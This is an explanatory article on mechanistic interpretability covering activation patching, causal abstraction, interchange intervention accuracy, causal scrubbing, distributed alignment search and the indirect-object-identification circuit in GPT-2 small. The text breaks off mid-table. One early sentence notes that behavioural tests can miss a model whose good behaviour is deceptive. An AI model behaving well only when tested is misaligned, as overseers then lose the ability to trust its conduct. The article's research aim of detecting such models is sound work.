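# Human-readable algorithms for language tasks, and how well they predict what language models compute

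## What it means to describe a language task as an algorithm

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, ranks "Mary" well above "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a three-step rule that produces the same answer: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs more than once, and output the name that remains.

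A procedure like this, short enough to read and with named intermediate results, is a high-level algorithm. Nobody programmed it into GPT-2 small. Training adjusted the model's 117 million parameters until it predicted the next word well, and those parameters encode whatever method it uses to predict "Mary". The three-step rule is a hypothesis about that method. Testing such hypotheses is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks.

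Researchers want such an account mostly for practical reasons. Wang and colleagues hoped that knowing a model's mechanism would make it easier to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and to fix its errors. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a safety reason, which is that behavioural tests can miss a model whose good behaviour is deceptive. They also warn that explaining a behaviour does not automatically make it controllable. An algorithm that fails to predict the model serves none of these purposes, however sensible it looks.

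### Fixing the task

To be testable, a task needs a more precise definition than "choosing the right name". Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, define a task by a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer to each, and a measure of success. For the name task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates. In one, two friends find something and one gives it to the other; in another, two people argue and one then speaks to the other. A program filled the templates at random with English first names and common words for places and objects. The right answer is always the name that occurs once.

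Every filler word is a single token. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and a common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is usually split into several. Single-token fillers keep each role at the same position in every prompt built from a given template, so averaging over those prompts is meaningful. They also let the model give the answer in one prediction instead of several.

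A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how its answers are scored. Zhang and colleagues compare only the two names and count the one with the higher score as the model's answer. GPT-2 small is right on about 99% of prompts by that measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, let models produce any word on their version of the task. GPT-2 small then scored 92%, and Llama-3.1 8B, a model nearly 70 times its size, scored only 71%. The larger model can presumably tell which name is correct, but it may have continued more of the sentences in some other way.

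Researchers also need a contrast set, which pairs each prompt with a partner that differs in a chosen respect. Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no single answer is plausible. The choice of partner changes the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the partner prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is not quite the original problem.

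Researchers choose tasks this narrow because they can state the right answer and know how it should change when they change one word. The model also has to be capable of the task. GPT-2 small answered essentially none of the addition questions in *MIB*, so there is little point in looking for its method of adding. Wang and colleagues compare their case to a model organism in biology, studied closely in the hope that the findings are common elsewhere. But they chose the name task partly because a readable algorithm for it exists. Success on tasks selected that way is weak evidence about the many things language models do for which nobody can write a short rule.

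### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are most current language models. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in this case, and each layer adds something to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. If h is the residual stream when it enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

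h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, 144 in all. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector from that position with "key" vectors from the same position and all earlier ones. These comparisons produce a set of weights that sum to one. The head then adds up "value" vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights and writes the result into the residual stream. This is how information about "Mary", the second word of the prompt, can reach the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

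An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLP layers as transforming it and often retrieving facts. Heads and MLP layers are the components that most studies alter. A component's activation is the set of numbers it produces on a given input. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, researchers can split the final total into each component's contribution.

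At the last position, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds between the two. GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.56 on the name task, and a difference of that size corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a general tendency to produce a name after "gave a drink to".

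### Ablation, patching and circuits

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing the information it carries and measuring the effect. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's usual average output. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts, which erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. For example, suppose a head signals that some name has occurred twice. Every prompt in the name task repeats a name, so averaging over those prompts would preserve the signal, while averaging over a contrast set of prompts with three different names removes it. Resample ablation uses the activation from one particular contrast prompt, so the replacement is a value the component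 actually produces.

Patching is a more general operation in which the model runs on one prompt while the researcher inserts activations recorded on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one component's activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

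Activation patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country each leads. The swap locates components that deal with the person but misses those that make the answer a country.

The direction of the patch also affects what the experiment tests. Inserting activations from the ordinary prompt into the contrast run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If the behaviour requires both component A and component B, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, corrupting them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Real models contain such backups. In GPT-2 small, some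 attention heads take over copying names when researchers ablate the heads that normally do it.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, on someone's claim, carries out a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the word operationally, for a sparse subset that recovers much of the model's performance under a stated intervention. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the task score survives. Mueller and colleagues define this quantity, circuit faithfulness, as

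F = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the average logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the whole model. The number belongs to the circuit and the ablation method jointly: when Zhang and colleagues tested the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, F was 0.96 under mean ablation and 0.64 under resampling.

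### Right answers, sufficient parts and the procedure itself

"The model uses this algorithm" can mean that the algorithm gives the right answers, that someone has found a set of components sufficient for the task, or that the network carries out the algorithm's steps. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Correct answers alone establish very little about which algorithm a system uses. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm that solves it, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies his scheme to language models. Marr illustrated it with a cash register. As summarized on the teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, the problem is addition, the algorithm adds the lowest digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9, and the parts are wires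 and transistors. A register that looked up answers in a stored table of 10,000 sums would use a different algorithm but give the same answer for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) makes the general point that, over a finite set of inputs, infinitely many algorithms produce the same outputs as any given one, so having the same outputs is the weakest kind of equivalence between algorithms.

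Two adding machines can give the same answers on a set of sums but compute them differently. To add 27 and 15, one machine adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. If someone forces the carry to 0, it gives 32. The other machine looks up the answer in a table, so it has no carry to change. It also has no entry for 127 + 15, which the first machine can add without any new parts.

A sufficient set of components shows where a network can carry out a task, but not what procedure it follows. The whole model is trivially sufficient for everything it does, and a list of attention heads contains no steps until somebody works out what each head contributes. The model may also use more than one procedure for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises the standard workflow for assuming, without testing, that the model handles every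 prompt by the same computation. That workflow averages importance scores over all the prompts for a task and returns one circuit, so it would do so even if the model used one method for half the templates and another for the rest.

Models that behave alike can also differ inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six were about 99% accurate on the name task. In a patching test, carrying the answer from one prompt to another required at least three heads in GPT-2 small and at least two in each of the others.

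The claim that a network follows a procedure is stronger than the other two. It requires, roughly, that the algorithm's intermediate results correspond to identifiable parts of the network, and that changing an intermediate result has the same effect as changing the corresponding part. This condition needs a formal definition to be of much use.

### Five things an algorithm may predict

How well an algorithm predicts a model depends on what it has to predict. The easiest things to predict are the model's ordinary answers to prompts from the templates. The three-step rule predicts these very well, but so do competing rules. For example, Wang and colleagues also describe the task as outputting the name that is not the subject of the last clause, and on their templates this rule always gives the same answer as the three-step rule.

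Changing the prompt can distinguish the three-step rule from the rule about the subject. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives anything away makes both names occur twice. The three-step rule then drops both names and returns nothing, while the rule about the subject still returns Mary. GPT-2 small still preferred Mary on most prompts of this kind, but much less reliably than before, a pattern neither rule predicts.

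The model's mistakes are harder to predict. Error agreement is the share of a model's wrong answers that an explanation reproduces exactly. The three-step rule is always right on the original templates, so it reproduces none of the model's errors there. With two candidate names, only one wrong answer is possible, but on a subtraction task with a hundred candidate answers, the explanation has to produce the same wrong number as the model. To do well on this measure, an algorithm needs a step that can fail in the same circumstances as the model does.

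An algorithm may also have to predict the effect of interventions on the model's internals. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, so it should help answer questions about what would happen if things were different. If the three-step rule describes GPT-2 small, some part of the network should record which name is repeated. Changing that record from John to Mary, while keeping the prompt the same, should switch the output to John.

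The most demanding target is the full probability distribution over the vocabulary. On the name task, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and the rest is spread over the other name and every other token. One of Zhang and Nanda's measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), where P is the model's distribution and Q is the explanation's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Researchers can score a circuit this way because it produces logits. The three-step rule produces only a name, so they could score it only after adding an account of how strongly the model favours that name and what else it might say.

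## When a network counts as running an algorithm

The usual formal definition of running an algorithm comes from causal abstraction, a theory that researchers have also used to relate detailed and coarse descriptions of weather, brains and epidemics. Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the theory has several versions, with no consensus on which one suits which situation. Their shared central requirement is that changing the detailed system (here, the network) and then translating the result into coarse terms gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the coarse description (the algorithm).

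### The algorithm as a causal graph

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of others. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it gives a graph that runs from inputs through intermediate variables to outputs. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value. The variables downstream then take whatever values follow from it.

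Verb agreement makes a small example. After "Today the key to the cabinets", the next word should be "is", because "key", the head noun of the subject, is singular. People sometimes write "are" instead, because "cabinets" is closer to the verb. Two short algorithms capture these two habits. Both take as input the number (singular or plural) of the head noun, the number of the nearest noun, and the time word that opens the sentence. Both have one intermediate variable, Number, which is the number the verb will take:

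Head-noun rule: Number = number of the head noun

Nearest-noun rule: Number = number of the nearest noun

In both, Number and the time word together fix the output, which is "is", "are", "was" or "were".

The two rules give the same answer for "Today the key to the cabinet" and for any other sentence whose nouns are all singular or all plural. They give different answers when the nouns differ in number, so ordinary prompts are enough to tell which rule fits a model's answers better. But we cannot tell from those answers whether anything inside the model plays the role of Number, since the model might work like the adding machine that looks up its sums in a table.

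### Swapping a variable between two sentences

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the source and notes the value of one variable, then runs it on the base with that variable fixed to the source's value. Take "Today the key to the cabinets" as the base and "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet" as the source:

| | Head-noun rule | Nearest-noun rule |
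|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | is | are |
| Source, unchanged | were | was |
| Base, with Number from the source | are | is |

Under the head-noun rule, the swap gives "are". The test is informative because this differs from the model's answers to both the base and the source sentence. If the researcher copied all the activations at the last position of the last layer, the model would answer "were" whatever method it had used. A model that answers "are" has combined the number from one sentence with the tense from the other, so it must hold them in a form that lets a researcher change one without the other.

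The nearest-noun column shows how a swap can appear to support the wrong rule. A model that follows the head-noun rule outputs "is" before any swap. If the researcher swaps activations that have no effect, the model still outputs "is", which matches the nearest-noun rule's prediction by accident. Researchers therefore need to compare the results of swaps with the model's ordinary answers.

To make the same swap in the network, the researcher has to specify which activations stand for Number. An alignment map does this by assigning each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network and translating the activations there into values of the variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show how to build the translation for an intermediate variable by matching the part's activation on each input to the value that the algorithm computes for the variable on that input. If two inputs produce the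 same activation but different values of the variable, no translation exists and the alignment fails.

Write A for the algorithm, M for the network, Z for a variable, L for the part aligned with it, b for the base and s for the source. The hypothesis that L plays the role of Z is then

A with Z set to Z(s), run on b = M with L set to L(s), run on b

for every pair of inputs b and s.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three digits. The proposed algorithm adds the first two digits, then adds the third. If the network runs this algorithm on 1, 2, 3, replacing its intermediate sum with the one from 4, 5, 6 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They then describe a network with three neurons that hold x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output depends only on the second neuron. A probe, a small model trained to read information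 off activations, would recover x + y perfectly from the first neuron. But swapping that neuron's value leaves the output at 6, because the network never uses it.

### From single swaps to a score

Real networks rarely pass for every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

Suppose, with invented counts, that a researcher tests 200 swaps of Number. In 100 of them the source's two nouns have the same number, so both rules predict the same verb, and the model produces it 96 times. In the other 100 the source's nouns differ. There the model produces the head-noun rule's verb 82 times, the nearest-noun rule's verb 14 times and some other word 4 times. The scores are

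Head-noun rule: (96 + 82) / 200 = 89%

Nearest-noun rule: (96 + 14) / 200 = 55%

The nearest-noun rule scored 55% overall, although it was right on only 14% of the swaps where the two rules make different predictions. If the researcher had used only sources with matching nouns, both rules would have scored 96%. Readers therefore need to know which swaps were used to interpret an IIA figure.

Causal abstraction proper asks for more than a high IIA. Let τ be the function that translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Then the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

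τ(state of M after intervention i) = state of A after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the alignment covers. This equation involves all the algorithm's variables, whereas IIA compares only final outputs. For that reason, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out, even a perfect IIA does not certify that the abstraction holds.

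Méloux and colleagues also tested how well such scores work, using ten simulated systems with accepted explanations. They broke either the system or the explanation and checked which of more than thirty measures could tell valid pairs from broken ones. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only when they also altered the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. In the agreement example, that means disturbing activations outside the part aligned with Number and checking that the verb's number does not change.

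### Inference with quantifiers

Geiger and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a hard language task. The model takes two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" (a contradiction), and classifies the first as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither. The sentences combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. A known algorithm finds the right label by working out the logical relation between each pair of matching words, then combining these into relations between phrases, and so on up a tree to the whole sentences.

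BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on general text, reached 88.5% on the test set after further training on this task. An older kind of network, a bidirectional LSTM trained from scratch, reached 46.3%. Geiger and colleagues asked whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree. For each intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object phrases, they wrote a simplified algorithm that computes that variable and uses it to get the final answer. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and, for each candidate location, ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs.

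No variable passed on every pair, so they searched for the largest set of examples on which the algorithm always held. They treated each example as a point and joined two points if the swap worked in both directions. The simplified algorithm and the network always agree on the inputs in a clique, which is a set in which every point is joined to every other. For almost all the variables, BERT had cliques covering a substantial share of the 1,000 examples, while the LSTM's cliques were much smaller. The best location for the object-phrase relation was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object, but probes found information about that relation at nearly every location.

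The result is weaker than it may sound, because a clique had to contain only one pair for which the swap should change the answer. Many of its pairs may have tested little more than whether an irrelevant change leaves the output alone. The search also picks out its inputs after the fact, and it gives no rule for telling whether a new sentence pair belongs to the set, which someone would need to predict BERT. The training data had also included labelled pairs of phrases, one for each intermediate relation in the tree, and without them BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment shows that a network taught the intermediate steps can learn to use them roughly as intended, but not that networks find such steps by themselves.

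### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests whether an output changes as predicted. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2022) instead makes every replacement that, according to the hypothesis, should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping from each node of the algorithm to a node of the network.

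The procedure starts at the output and works back to the inputs. If the hypothesis treats a part of the network as irrelevant, the procedure replaces that part's activation with its activation on a random input. If the hypothesis says a part represents a variable, the replacement comes from another input on which the variable has the same value. Under the head-noun rule, for example, the activations for Number can come from any sentence whose head noun has the same number, and information about the nearest noun can come from any sentence. The procedure makes all the replacements in the same run, and the score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

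The team first tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They claimed that some attention heads check that the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while another head checks that the nesting never goes below zero. When they specified in more detail how the model computes the first check, the replacements preserved 88% of performance. When they did this for the second check instead, the replacements preserved 84%. Specifying both in detail meant mixing activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, and this preserved 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to be wrong.

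The second case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. In a two-layer model, the usual account of this behaviour preserved only 35% of performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the model match three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding paths for information from the first layer, and treating three heads as special cases. The revised hypothesis predicts the model much better, but it is more complicated than the original one-line rule.

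Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If the nouns in every sentence matched in number, the head-noun and nearest-noun rules would score the same. The method can also overrate an incomplete hypothesis, because it scrambles the signal from any attention heads the hypothesis leaves out. If those heads work against the right answer on the inputs tested, scrambling them may raise the score. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented that the paper's main contribution was negative. In his view, no one had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and the low scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. The numbers above are consistent with both his comment and another commenter's reply that the method had gone on to confirm several explanations of very small models.

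### Variables spread across many neurons

The early interchange tests aligned each variable with its own group of neurons and tried candidate locations one by one. This is slow, and each of the 154 sets of swaps in the quantifier study took more than an hour. A researcher who tests the wrong alignments may also miss structure that is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges.

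Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a two-neuron network to show how the right location can still give the wrong verdict. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the variable for the first input. The algorithm gives "true". Copying neuron h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network answers "false". The algorithm seems to fail.

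The only problem is that each neuron mixes both inputs. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁ exactly, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals x₂. Swapping the first combination instead of the first neuron brings the sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The two variables lie along axes rotated 20 degrees from the neuron axes.

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such axes automatically. It leaves the network's weights alone and trains a rotation of the activations at a chosen location, adjusting it by gradient descent until swaps in the rotated space produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. In the description given by *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the rotated activations divide into one subspace (a set of directions) for each variable and a remainder that should have no effect on the behaviour. If P is the projection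 onto the subspace for a variable, the swap replaces the base's activation h_b with

h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source's activation. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a task from psychology in which the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is yes if both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. They measured an IIA of 100% for a small network trained on the task and an algorithm that checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They also got 100% on a simple entailment task, using a language model they had fine-tuned and an algorithm whose one variable records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

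The two perfect scores had different explanations. In the entailment model, the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the words broke down into separate representations of the two words. The model had not yet computed how they were related. The other network's representations of sameness did not break down in this way. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so IIA could not distinguish the two cases without further analysis of the subspaces.

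### Comparing prices in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to a much larger model, Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained by Stanford researchers to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and an amount, and told Alpaca to say yes only if the amount was in the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and searched for each algorithm's variables in Alpaca, using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions a variable needs.

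| Algorithm | Variable or variables swapped | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | whether it is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | the two bounds as one unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

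Alpaca evidently compares the amount with the bounds and carries the results forward as yes-or-no values. The scores do not distinguish between the top two algorithms, but they do not need to, because the lower-bound algorithm is the both-bounds algorithm with one comparison moved into the output step. The low scores in the last two rows need careful interpretation because the search covered only token positions from the amount onwards. The bounds come earlier in the prompt, and Alpaca may well store the range there.

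A learned rotation of this size has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, so it might create the structure it seems to find. Wu and colleagues ran the search on a randomly initialised model of the same design, which could not do the task, and it still reached an IIA of up to 69%. Always giving the most common answer would score about the same, and the IIA fell to zero when they changed the prompts. The Alpaca alignments did transfer to new prompts. An alignment learned for the range 5.49 to 8.49 gave an IIA of 0.95 for 2.51 to 5.51, and the both-bounds alignment still gave 0.83 with irrelevant text in front of the prompt or with "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no". This transfer is better evidence than the original 0.90, because the rotation was not fitted to the new prompts. Other researchers have since proved that a sufficiently flexible search can make almost any algorithm pass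 the test.

The test gives weaker evidence about Alpaca's mistakes. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the both-bounds algorithm had an IIA of 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. That may be true, but a swap that does nothing can also count as a success here. There are only two possible answers, so when a swap should flip the algorithm's answer, the flipped answer matches the wrong one the model already gave. Like the three-step rule for names, all four algorithms always give the right answer, so they predict none of these mistakes. As Wu and colleagues note, a model that makes mistakes could reach an IIA of 100% only with an algorithm that reproduces them.

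### Is this what computational explanation needs?

Philosophers were asking what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation long before anyone could inspect a language model. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the states of the computation, with matching transitions. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is too easy to meet, because with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any system would count as carrying out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the computation.

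*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, turns that reply into a definition. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a change of variables such as DAS's rotation of activations. A computational explanation has to provide answers to what-if questions, and this relation guarantees that answers derived from the algorithm also hold for the system.

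The definition also helps to settle when an internal state represents something. The three philosophers require that the state carry information about the thing, that the system use this information, and that the state be capable of getting it wrong. Swaps test whether a model uses the information, but the third requirement is harder to account for. Suppose that a model usually follows the head-noun rule but writes "are" after "the key to the cabinets" because its activations for Number hold "plural". Strictly, the model implements a different algorithm, one with an exception for this sentence. It is natural to say instead that the model misrepresents the number and that this explains the error, but that means preferring the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that one reason to prefer it may be that simpler algorithms predict more.

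They also take seriously the old worry about triviality. If any redescription of the network is allowed, however contorted, then under their definition nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm that fits its behaviour. They keep the definition but deny that every implementation is explanatory. A good explanation must also predict what the model will do on untried inputs, and this requires the algorithm to be encoded in a way native to the network, so that new inputs map to the right variables. This seems right, but it means that causal abstraction relative to a fixed set of inputs is only part of what a user of the explanation wants. Much still depends on whether the explanation generalises, which is an empirical question.

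### Writing the algorithm first

In all these tests, the researcher writes down an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where". One objection is that researchers must guess the algorithm before they have studied the model. If the model uses a method that nobody thought of, every candidate will score badly, and the scores will not help researchers decide what to try next. A bad score also does not rule a candidate out, because the search may have missed the variable or the network may encode it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. The approach also works only for behaviours for which someone can write an algorithm.

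Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, add that much of this work goes unused, because IIA depends only on the algorithm's output after a swap and not on its steps. Their method therefore needs only a list of the answers that a variable can produce and a rule for which answer a swap should yield. For multiple-choice questions where the variable is the position of the right option, the list is the four option labels, and the rule is that a swap should make the model choose the base question's label at the position of the source's right answer. If the base question's labels are X, C, P and A, and the source's right answer was fourth, the model should now answer A. The training targets come from the model's own answers, so no one has to supply correct ones. Given the same data, the method did about as well on the *MIB* benchmark as DAS-style training with the full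 algorithm. On science questions, a subspace trained this way followed the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers.

The method still needs a guess about which variable to look for, and for some variables, such as the carry in an addition, listing the possible answers requires solving the problem anyway. It also doesn't show how the model arrives at the variable. An advantage of testing a full algorithm is that rival procedures can fail, as the midpoint rule did in Alpaca. But two full algorithms that give the same output after every swap tested still get the same IIA score, however different their steps.

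## Choosing between two names: the best-studied case

Wang and colleagues knew from the start that the three-step rule solves the name task, but they worked backward from GPT-2 small's output. They found the attention heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and at each stage tried to work out what the heads were doing. A causal abstraction study would instead have begun by assigning the rule's variables to parts of the model. Their search produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Other researchers have since re-examined much of this circuit, so the name task is a good place to compare a readable rule with the model's mechanism.

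Each of the 15 templates comes in two orders. The repeated name can be second in the pair ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") or first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). The rule ignores this difference, but it matters a great deal inside the model. The baseline for the experiments below is the intact model's average logit difference of 3.56. The intact model gives the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

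### Path patching

If a researcher patches one head's output in the ordinary way, every later component can respond to the change. A large effect then shows that the head matters, but the head might act on the output itself or only through other heads. Path patching isolates a single route. To test whether a sending head directly affects some receiver, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and on its partner from the three-name contrast set, and save the output of every head.
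2. Run the ordinary prompt again with the sending head's output taken from the partner. Hold all other heads at their saved outputs and let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the input that reaches the receiver in this run. Since the other heads could not react, any change in it came through the residual stream and the MLP layers.
4. Run the ordinary prompt once more, insert only the recorded input at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of the route.

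The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or it can be the queries, keys or values of particular heads. Each measurement is an average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

With the final state as the receiver, only a few heads mattered. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. At the last word of the prompt, "to", these heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. The name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

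Wang and colleagues next asked why name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which attend from "to" back to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John". They named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the last clause, which is always the repeated name.

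The S-inhibition heads take their information from the second "John", so Wang and colleagues searched there next. They found two heads that attend from the second "John" to the first, which they called duplicate-token heads. Two others attend to "went", the word after the first "John". These are induction heads, which usually continue a repeated sequence. They can find "went" because previous-token heads have already recorded at that position that the word before it was "John". A further search, through the S-inhibition heads' keys, found one more duplicate-token head and two more induction heads with less clear attention patterns.

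| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it is "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry information from the second "John" to "to", and turn the name movers away from "John" |
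| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to the names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little unless the name movers are missing |

Several of these heads play the same roles outside the task. Wang and colleagues fed the model random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test, though it seems to find repeated names in ordinary text.

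### A pointer instead of a name

Wang and colleagues matched three of the classes to the three steps of the rule. Duplicate-token heads find the repeated name, S-inhibition heads remove it, and name movers output what is left. This is a fair summary, but it leaves out what the heads pass to each other. The natural variable in the rule is the repeated name, John. The S-inhibition heads transmit some information about the name, which Wang and colleagues called the token signal, but more about where the name first appeared, the position signal.

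To tell the two apart, Wang and colleagues ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced the output of the four S-inhibition heads with the output those heads gave on a different prompt. The table shows the six cases for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with example names filled in. A positive logit difference means the model prefers Mary. The last column gives the three-step rule's answer if the four heads stand for a variable that holds the repeated name.

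| Names in the source prompt | Position | Identity | Measured | 2.31P + 0.99T | Name-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
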